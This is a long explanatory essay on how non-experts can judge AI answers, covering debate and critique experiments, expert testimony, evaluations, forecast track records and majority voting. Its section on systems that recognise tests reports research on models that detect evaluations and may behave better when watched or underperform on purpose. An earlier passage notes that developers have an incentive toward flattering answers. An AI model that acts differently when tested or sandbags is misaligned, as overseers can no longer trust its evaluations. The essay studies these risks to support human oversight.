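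The judges' score was macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 for right answers is the harmonic mean of the share of approved answers that are right and the share of right answers that the judge approves. The F1 for wrong answers uses the matching shares for rejected answers. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43 out of 100.

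The researchers also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves. Debate raised the scores clearly in three of the five pairings:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate | Judges who checked for themselves: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
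| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by lowering the share of wrong answers that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since adding a second consultant on the coding tasks didn't close the gap.

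In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking after the critic had spoken. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, we can't tell from five pairings whether either one would have been enough. The debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five, so this alone was not sufficient for success.

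The arguments after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or the full debate. So a judge can get nearly all the benefit from a single written critique, at least on tasks like these. The later rounds might still be useful in training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

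### Invented faults

Elasky and colleagues describe earlier work on written critiques. In studies by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024, critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code. Saunders's group also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. In both studies, the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

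A critic's invented faults matter most when most answers are right. Suppose that 1,500 of 2,000 answers are right, and that a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It objects to 400 wrong answers and 300 right ones, and misses the other 100 wrong answers. A judge who rejects every answer with an objection loses 300 right answers, and 92% of the accepted answers are right. If the judge can test each objection and dismiss the 300 bad ones, the judge keeps all 1,500 right answers, and 94% of the accepted answers are right.

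An objection is useful when the judge can test it. "This code returns the wrong total for an empty list" takes a few seconds to try, while "this code looks fragile" isn't much help. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing faults. A judge therefore shouldn't take a critic's approval as proof, particularly when the critic is a copy of the system that wrote the answer and may miss the same mistakes.

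### A procedure, and what to test first

The evidence supports a simple procedure. The system commits to an answer and gives its reasons. A separate system, which may agree or disagree, then writes one critique and must describe any flaw precisely enough that someone can test it. The judge tests the claimed flaw before deciding. If the objection depends on judgement, several people can decide separately and vote. More rounds of argument are worth adding only if trials show that they improve verdicts.

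Before relying on a critic, the judge should try it on questions of the same kind whose answers are already known. Some of the answers being judged should contain the kinds of errors the system makes in practice. The trial should measure how often the judge is right without help, with the system's own defence of the answer it chose, and with the critique. It should also measure how often the critic is right on its own, since a critic no better than the judge adds little. Including a few false objections will show whether the judge checks objections or just accepts them.

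A good result on code is weak evidence that a critic will help with medical or legal questions, where objections are harder to test, or with answers much harder than those in the trial, where the critic may no longer be able to find the flaws. If the answer depends on a long chain of steps, the judge can ask the critic how likely it is that some step is wrong, even if the critic can't say which. If the critic says an error is quite likely, the judge has a reason to ask for a shorter or more robust argument before accepting the conclusion.

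## Judging the source as a layperson judges an expert

When a judge can't test an answer, and no critic can point to a flaw that the judge could confirm, the judge can still assess the source. People do this when they choose a surgeon or decide whether to believe a witness. Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson can ever have good reasons for such trust.

### Whether trust in experts is blind

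The philosopher John Hardwig argued in two papers, from 1985 and 1991, that laypeople trust experts blindly, because they don't have the experts' reasons and couldn't assess them. He didn't think they were wrong to trust experts, since a person can gain knowledge this way. He thought scientists were often in the same position. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for every part of the experiment.

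Other philosophers, including Burge, replied that trust needs no special reasons to begin with. Burge's defence of computer proofs relied on this idea. Richard Foley agreed that it is reasonable to be influenced by someone even without evidence that they are reliable. This view is appealing partly because nobody has personally checked enough of what people say to infer that people are generally reliable.

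Goldman doubted that the evidence is so thin. Small children mostly hear people talk about things that the child and the speaker can both see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, so they learn early that speakers usually know what they are talking about. This experience gives less reason to trust an AI system, which can write about a cat without having seen one.

Even if trust is the right starting point, what a listener learns about a speaker can strengthen or destroy that trust. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You might reasonably believe them, until you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold. An AI system can likewise write a convincing summary of a document it never opened. If the software logs which files the system opened, the judge can find this out.

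### Two experts who disagree

Default trust doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can believe both. Goldman's novice/two-expert problem is how a layperson can justifiably trust one over the other without becoming an expert too. Scientists can judge a colleague partly by their own opinions on the subject, but a novice has no opinions worth relying on. Similarly, jurors who hear two eyewitnesses disagree didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for evidence like this about people who claim knowledge.

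He defines an expert as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than almost everyone else and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than a badly misinformed public isn't enough. He also allows a weaker sense of the word, in which an expert knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it but may still reach wrong conclusions.

This weaker kind of expertise is often easier to verify in an AI system. Answering "Which treatment is best for me?" takes expertise in the full sense, while answering "What do the main guidelines recommend, and where do specialists disagree?" takes only knowledge of other people's views. A patient can check the second answer against the guidelines.

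Goldman also divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which a novice can't verify, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. "This mutation makes the enzyme less active" is esoteric for most people, but "the trial had 40 patients" is exoteric, because anyone can look it up. Most of the important steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion either.

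Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge between two experts: their arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and other experts' appraisals of them. He thinks track records may be the best of the five, though novices often don't have access to them.

### Arguments, and what fluency is worth

An argument can justify a belief directly if the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This rarely happens when only experts can assess the premises. An argument can also justify a belief indirectly, through how the experts argue. Suppose one expert answers everything the other says, while the other never manages to reply. The novice can't tell whether the answers are any good, but one explanation for the pattern is that the first expert knows more. If so, that expert is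 more likely to be right.

Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker evidence, since a coached witness can have both. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that a confident manner is especially unreliable where people will pay a lot for it, as they do in court. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. In arguments about climate change, for example, an industry's paid advocate can have a smooth reply to everything.

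Fluency is even weaker evidence when it comes from an AI system. A person who talks easily about kidney disease has usually spent years learning about it. Developers train language models to write fluently about everything, so a model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally fluent, fluency has a Bayes factor of 1 and the judge should ignore it. That is hard in practice, because jargon and length can sway people's verdicts, as Liu's detective stories showed.

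A judge can ask the same AI system to argue for opposite answers in two separate conversations, a test that a human expert doesn't allow. If the arguments seem equally convincing, the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones on this question and shouldn't be swayed by either.

Checking the exoteric statements, those a layperson can verify, also helps, but it can mislead. A human expert who misreports the size of a trial may have been careless elsewhere too. Accurate figures are weaker evidence of good judgment in an AI system with a search tool, which may copy every figure correctly and still misjudge what the studies show.

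### From credentials to evaluations

Most patients never hear their doctor argue with a rival, so they rely on the approval of a medical school and a licensing board. Goldman regards such credentials as a form of agreement. An institution awards them once it is satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and knows the facts it considers fundamental. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the field behind it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful, even though their profession valued credentials highly.

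An AI system's closest equivalent to a credential is an evaluation, a test of how well it does certain tasks. Evaluations are better than diplomas in some ways, because researchers can ask a system thousands of questions and repeat the whole test the next day, which would be impractical with a surgeon.

But an exam designed for people relies on facts about people. A medical exam can cover a small part of medicine because someone who has learned enough to pass has normally learned much of the rest and spent time with patients. An AI system might pass after training on the same or very similar questions, and its score would then show little about how it would handle an unusual patient. A person's licence also stays with that person, while a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

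Goldman thinks it plausible that people trained by a proven expert will have comparable expertise. It is riskier to infer that a developer's new model is good because its last one did well, since a change in training can improve some abilities and damage others. A good test score is most useful when someone independent of the developer tested the current version on questions like those of the person judging it.

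### Who gains if the judge believes it

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to trust the other. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly and whose future work depends on giving strong testimony.

He also cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who looked at published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

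In the worst case, both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right, so 38 in every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion. The company studies would then have reached one for only 5 of those 38. If a company study didn't reach an unfavourable conclusion about a drug, the chance that the drug didn't deserve one would be 65% (62 out of 95), barely higher than the 62% chance before any study. The truth is probably less bad, because companies may choose to pay for studies of drugs that they already expect to do well.

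Novices can often find out who paid an expert, but they have much more trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares. For instance, researchers competing for funds may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and asking another member of the field won't reveal the exaggeration.

An AI system's developer earns money when people use the system, so the developer has a reason to train it to give answers that people like, which are not always the right ones. A shop that uses the system on its website can also instruct it to recommend the shop's own products. A court can make a human witness say who is paying them, but an AI system may have no accurate information about how its training affected its answers.

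Getting a disinterested second opinion is also harder. Asking another copy of the same model doesn't help, because it has the same developer. A rival company's model is a better choice when the companies' interests differ, such as on which company's product to buy, but the companies have much the same interest on whether AI products are worth paying for at all. The judge can sometimes test for bias by swapping the names in a question. If a system still prefers the same brand of phone after the judge swaps the brand names on two lists of features, the features aren't deciding its answer.

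### Can a novice use this evidence?

Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria point towards reliable experts and that people use them, but argues that applying them well takes expertise that novices lack. Suppose hardly anyone in a field cites a dissenter's work. Mainstream scientists say the work is poor, and the dissenter says that journals won't publish unpopular ideas. Deciding who is right requires knowing a good deal about the field.

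Experts who make confident judgements in fields outside their own are doing what philosophers call "epistemic trespassing". Levy thinks a novice who tries to judge between experts does something similar, with equally unreliable results. The criteria can only extend a person's existing trust to new sources, so someone who starts with a crank will be led to other cranks. They are therefore least useful to people who have no idea whom to trust or who already trust the wrong side. Levy recommends giving up on the novice/two-expert problem and working to improve the trust people already have.

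This objection is strongest for public controversies in which both sides have skilled speakers and impressive titles. It is weaker elsewhere. A layperson can find out who paid for a cancer study without knowing anything about cancer, but needs that knowledge to work out how far the money distorted the result. Levy also allows that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever both experts accept.

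People can also begin to trust a source without relying on other sources they already trust. For example, anyone can check the two factors a system gives for an RSA number by multiplying them. A correct answer gives them some evidence about the system, though little about the quality of its medical advice.

### Authorities and advisers

Once a person has chosen an expert, they still have to decide what to do with their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) argues that an authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons on the question rather than being added to them, an idea she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The reasoning is that people who mix their own judgement with that of someone more reliable will tend to be less accurate than if they simply deferred.

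Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a patient answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A patient who sometimes overrules the doctor on a hunch will therefore do worse than one who never does.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who sets aside all their own reasons has no way to recognise an outrageous claim. If a trusted leader tells followers that a group of people is inferior, the followers need their own reasons to reject the claim. Zagzebski's defenders can reply that such a claim shows the leader is no authority, but the followers can see this only by using the reasons they were supposed to have set aside. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, who offer evidence and explanations for the listener to weigh.

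In the doctor and patient example, the two views lead to the same answers. The adviser view only changes how confident the patient should be, which is 93% when the doctor and patient agree and 86% when they don't. The difference between the views matters when the patient knows something specific that the doctor doesn't, such as a bad reaction to penicillin that isn't in the medical record. The patient should speak up, and should refuse the penicillin if the doctor ignores the warning.

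Lackey's view is the safer one for AI systems, which often know only what the user has typed and may lack a relevant fact that the user has. But the doctor's example is still a reason not to overrule a system because of a vague feeling that it is wrong, if it has been right far more often than the user on similar questions.

### How courts decide which experts a jury may hear

Jurors are novices who can't research the witnesses, so courts screen expert evidence before jurors hear it. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that James Frye could not use an early lie detector test in his defence against a murder charge, because the method behind it had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

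The result of the Frye test depends heavily on who counts as the field. The forensic dentists who practised bite-mark comparison accepted it, and many courts admitted it for decades. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for using bite marks to identify one person to the exclusion of all others.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Trial judges now consider whether the method can be tested, how often it goes wrong, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether it is generally accepted in its field. None of these is decisive alone. As Goldman points out, peer review and general acceptance both require the court to rely on the opinions of other experts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented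 in part, worried that the ruling would require trial judges to become amateur scientists. Levy makes much the same objection to Goldman.

Some states still use the Frye test. In 2024 a trial judge in Washington State applied it to a mobile phone video of a shooting, which the defence had enhanced with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the technique.

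Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony probably rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering a program's estimate of a car's speed from video without calling anyone to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such machine-generated evidence to the same standards, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. In a draft note, the committee responsible for the proposal suggested asking whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances similar to those of the case. For the speed estimate, a high average score on other kinds of video would not be enough.

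The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not yet law and, under the ordinary procedure, could not take effect before December 2027. It would govern only what evidence a jury may hear, and jurors would still have to decide how far to believe that evidence.

### Two panels of specialists in November 2026

Courts ask specialists to assess one another's methods, and AI companies have begun to do something similar with their hardest results. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is the first half of a $1 million prize problem. *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (Lausson, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first let only five outsiders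 read the proof, including the Nobel laureate David Gross and an author of the problem's official statement.

The public could judge the committee's credentials but not the proof, and it had reason to be cautious because OpenAI itself had approached the committee. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement from 3 November, that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal one. Mathematicians were pressing for the proof's release. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to publish the Lean code first and the 1,147 written pages later.

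By 25 November Douglas and colleagues had finished checking OpenAI's first submission. They wrote that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

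These criticisms make the committee's approval more convincing, because they show it was willing to publicly criticize the company that approached it. But while the committee kept the proof private, nobody else could check its work. Douglas and colleagues defended the delay as a way to publish the proof together with an explanation of what it establishes. They also conceded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. They released all the remaining material they had and marked each item as unassessed, so their endorsement doesn't cover that material.

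On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers a collection of its results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the rumours and alarming headlines that followed later in the month. Knodel points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any encryption that people use, and it takes a specialist to tell whether it does.

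The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which gave its view on 30 November in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG concluded that Anthropic's new method falls far short of breaking the current US standards, because it would take vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The group expected the method to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that they can quickly replace any one part.

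CIRG did not report checking the proofs itself, and it relied on other sources for some of its assessment. It used AI models to help estimate how much computation the method would need, but the estimate was so high that even a very large error wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

CIRG also repeated Anthropic's statement that the company had found no better attack on several other kinds of system. An outsider can't verify a failed search without knowing how hard anyone searched, so CIRG urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each.

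Two days later the US government issued a warning about different weaknesses in cryptography that the internet uses now. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had found these weaknesses separately, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results. CIRG's reassurance therefore doesn't cover them. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but they were still consulting the government on what to disclose, so outsiders had little to check.

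Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and both brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. This expensive change of plan is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of how long other people can safely wait.

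## Building a track record from questions that get settled

A layperson who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still count how often the expert turns out to be right. Goldman thought this track record might be better evidence than the expert's arguments, interests or reputation. But if laypeople can't judge an expert's answers, how can they tell which past ones were right?

Goldman's solution relies on questions that are hard to answer now but will be easy to answer later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with special training can say whether this is true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, onlookers can infer that the person has a way of knowing that they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

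Repairs work the same way. A driver who can't tell what is wrong with a car can still see whether it starts after a mechanic works on it. A success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. But some patients recover without treatment, so a fair test compares how quickly treated and untreated patients get better.

### Keeping the record

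To build a useful record, the judge first fixes the questions and the criteria for a right answer. The source then gives a probability for each question before anyone knows the outcome, and nobody may change or delete an answer afterwards. Once the outcomes are known, the judge scores every answer, including those that were badly wrong.

The US National Hurricane Center keeps a record like this, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecast Verification Report*. Every six hours, the center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed at eight points over the next five days. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with a careful reconstruction of what each storm did. If forecasters issue a special update between scheduled forecasts, the original forecast still counts.

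Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the center also measures skill:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline for a storm's track is a simple program that uses the storm's current motion and the history of past storms, but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official two-day forecasts in the Atlantic missed by 53 nautical miles on average, 72% less than the baseline. The center also set accuracy records in the eastern Pacific that year, but the baseline was also more accurate than usual there, which suggests that the storms were somewhat easier to forecast.

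### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.36. The judge averages the scores over many questions. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 will average 0.25.

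This way of scoring rewards honesty. Suppose a source thinks an event has probability q but states p. The score it should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the source says, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. So a source that wants the best average score should say what it believes.

If only first place counts, a forecaster may do better by gambling than by giving honest probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025, when the 2024 presidential election still looks like a coin toss. A forecaster who assumes one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a much better chance of ranking first than an honest forecaster has.

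A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. But a calibrated source can be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Their Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest can also be calibrated, but scores 0.12, and people can leave their umbrellas at home on the 0% days.

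Paleka and colleagues point out that calibration can also penalise useful forecasts. For example, someone who says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one is badly calibrated, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict the rain perfectly.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose a system answers 300 independent questions correctly. If its error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The judge can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is at most about 1%. In general, the bound after n answers without an error is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 correct answers with no errors. A single error in 300 answers raises the bound to about 1.6%.

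A track record contains fewer independent answers than its length suggests. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong together. Thirteen independent successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 21%. The 240 forecasts provide as much evidence as somewhere between 13 and 240 independent cases.

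A good short record can also come from luck. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who were estimating how often a biased coin lands heads and could see how well everyone had predicted past tosses. When the scientists adjusted their opinions towards those of the best predictors from the start, they ended up less accurate than if they had ignored each other, because some early leaders had just been lucky. They were much more accurate when they waited until they had 50 tosses to judge by.

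### Hurricane forecasts

AI hurricane forecasting now has a good public record. Most traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, but Google DeepMind's model learned from weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own". Even the developers can't fully explain why the model predicts wind speeds accurately from data much coarser than traditional models use, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls this an open research question.

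The Hurricane Center compares models only on identical sets of forecasts. In 2025 DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did better from two to five days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's lead over the official forecast had grown to as much as 30% at five days, while the two predicted wind speed about equally well.

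In October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model was outperforming the official forecasters even though they were already using it as one of their aids.

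Someone planning for a storm therefore has good reason to take the model's predicted track seriously without understanding how the model works. But steadiness matters as well as average error. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. The official forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

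A good record on one kind of question can also be misleading about another. The European Centre's AI weather model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it showed practically no skill at predicting how strong the storms would be. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut its error in predicting strength by two-thirds when the developers tried it on the 2025 storms, but the correction hasn't yet been tested over a full live season.

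### Forecasting scientific results

AI models have done much worse at forecasting science, even when they seem to reason well about it. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

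The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 79.2% of the time when choosing from four options how scientists would achieve an advance. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49.1% of the time. No model scored above 52.6% on these date questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a new kind of drug could strengthen opioids' pain relief in mice without worsening the opioids' side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, and when asked for a date it predicted November 2029. The result came out in December 2025.

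The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average. On the yes-or-no questions, the gap for the six models ranged from 16 to 31 points. A judge who had checked GPT-5.4's calibration only on the multiple-choice questions would have trusted it far too much on the yes-or-no questions, although both sets covered the same advances.

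The study is an imperfect test of forecasting. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on yes-or-no questions about advances that came before its cutoff and that it might have read about. Many of these questions described a real finding with some detail changed, so they may have tested knowledge of small details as much as foresight.

All six models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. This may be partly because the study asked for dates only for advances that had already appeared by March 2026. That left out advances that took longer than expected, so even a perfect forecaster would have looked too pessimistic. But the models made the same mistake on at least one question that was still open when they answered it. In May 2026, AI agents scored 83% on a test of using computers, earlier than all six models had predicted in April.

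Given the same evidence, people answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. But the comparison covered only 100 advances in AI, and some participants may have recognised the results. GPT-4o is also an old model, so we can't infer much from this about how people would do against current ones.

### From settled questions to unsettled ones

The main weakness of a track record is that it covers only questions that somebody could settle, while people often most need help with questions that nobody can settle. If a medical system makes 300 correct diagnoses, each confirmed by a blood test, this is good evidence that it is accurate on diseases that show up in blood tests, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate about a pain that no test can explain. The gap in accuracy could be especially large if developers trained the system on questions with checkable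 answers, because it may have improved mainly on those.

The choice of questions can subtly distort a track record. The Hurricane Center scores a five-day forecast only if the storm is still a tropical cyclone five days later. Huang notes that a top scientist who takes on only very hard problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague.

Testing a system on past events instead of waiting for new ones can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth, who was born in 1926, would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one published set were trivial for a similar reason.

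Some outcomes take years to arrive, so researchers may want to test a system on past events, but it is difficult to hide the outcomes from the system. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the results were about US politics, even though the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Researchers can instead give the system a fixed collection of old documents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cautions that researchers still need to check whether the results match performance on live questions.

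By the time a system has a long track record, its developer may also have replaced it. Google DeepMind has already updated the model that ran in the 2025 hurricane season. Running the old and new versions side by side on new questions shows whether the old record is still a good guide. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis in which all the current versions of DeepMind's model did about equally well on Isaias, which is reassuring but is evidence from only one storm.

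### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better during the test than afterwards, or deliberately do worse on the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families they studied, the newest model was the best at this.

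Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, which doesn't show that models think about being tested unprompted or act differently as a result. But a model's failure to mention a test isn't strong evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude and asked them afterwards whether they had been in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

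This matters less for hurricane forecasts, because the Hurricane Center scores the same forecasts that people use. There is no separate test for a model to recognise. A judge can get a similar advantage by scoring answers to real questions.

### Drawing questions at random

The best way to address several of these problems is to choose which answers to check only after the system has given them. Suppose a hospital has used a system to answer 10,000 medical questions. It picks 300 at random and takes as long as it needs to settle them, by following up patients, ordering extra tests or paying specialists to investigate. If all 300 answers prove right, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 10,000 are wrong, including those it never checks. As with random checks of a long answer, nobody could have prepared specially for the 300.

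This works only if the hospital can settle the questions it draws. Suppose 60 of the 300 can't be settled and the other 240 answers are right. The error rate is then at most about 1.2%, but only for the kind of question the hospital can settle. If the hospital counts all 60 unsettled answers as wrong, the upper bound for the full set of 10,000 is about 24%. It should report both numbers so that doctors can see how much they still have to take on trust.

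When nobody can settle a question, the judge can ask for predictions that follow from the answer and can be checked sooner. A system that predicts a school reform will raise wages in thirty years should be able to say how the reform will affect attendance in two. If attendance doesn't change as predicted, that counts against the answer. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, since the reform might improve attendance without raising wages.

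The judge can also test how well the record carries over to harder questions by setting aside some of the hardest questions that can be settled and comparing the system's accuracy on them with its accuracy on easier ones. If accuracy drops from 99% to 80%, the judge should expect it to be lower still on even harder questions. If it stays at 99%, the judge has some reason to trust the system on slightly harder questions, preferably starting with decisions that are easy to reverse.

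## Weighing agreement and disagreement among experts and systems

Patients with a hard decision often ask a second doctor, and anyone can put a question to five AI models in a minute. People naturally feel more confident when the answers agree. How much more confident they should be depends on how reliable each source is and whether the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

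In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

If five independent sources are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with enough sources the figure approaches 100%. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and adding more sources lowers the figure further.

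The size of the majority also matters. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with and each of five voters is independently right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time. A 3–2 vote is right only 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one.

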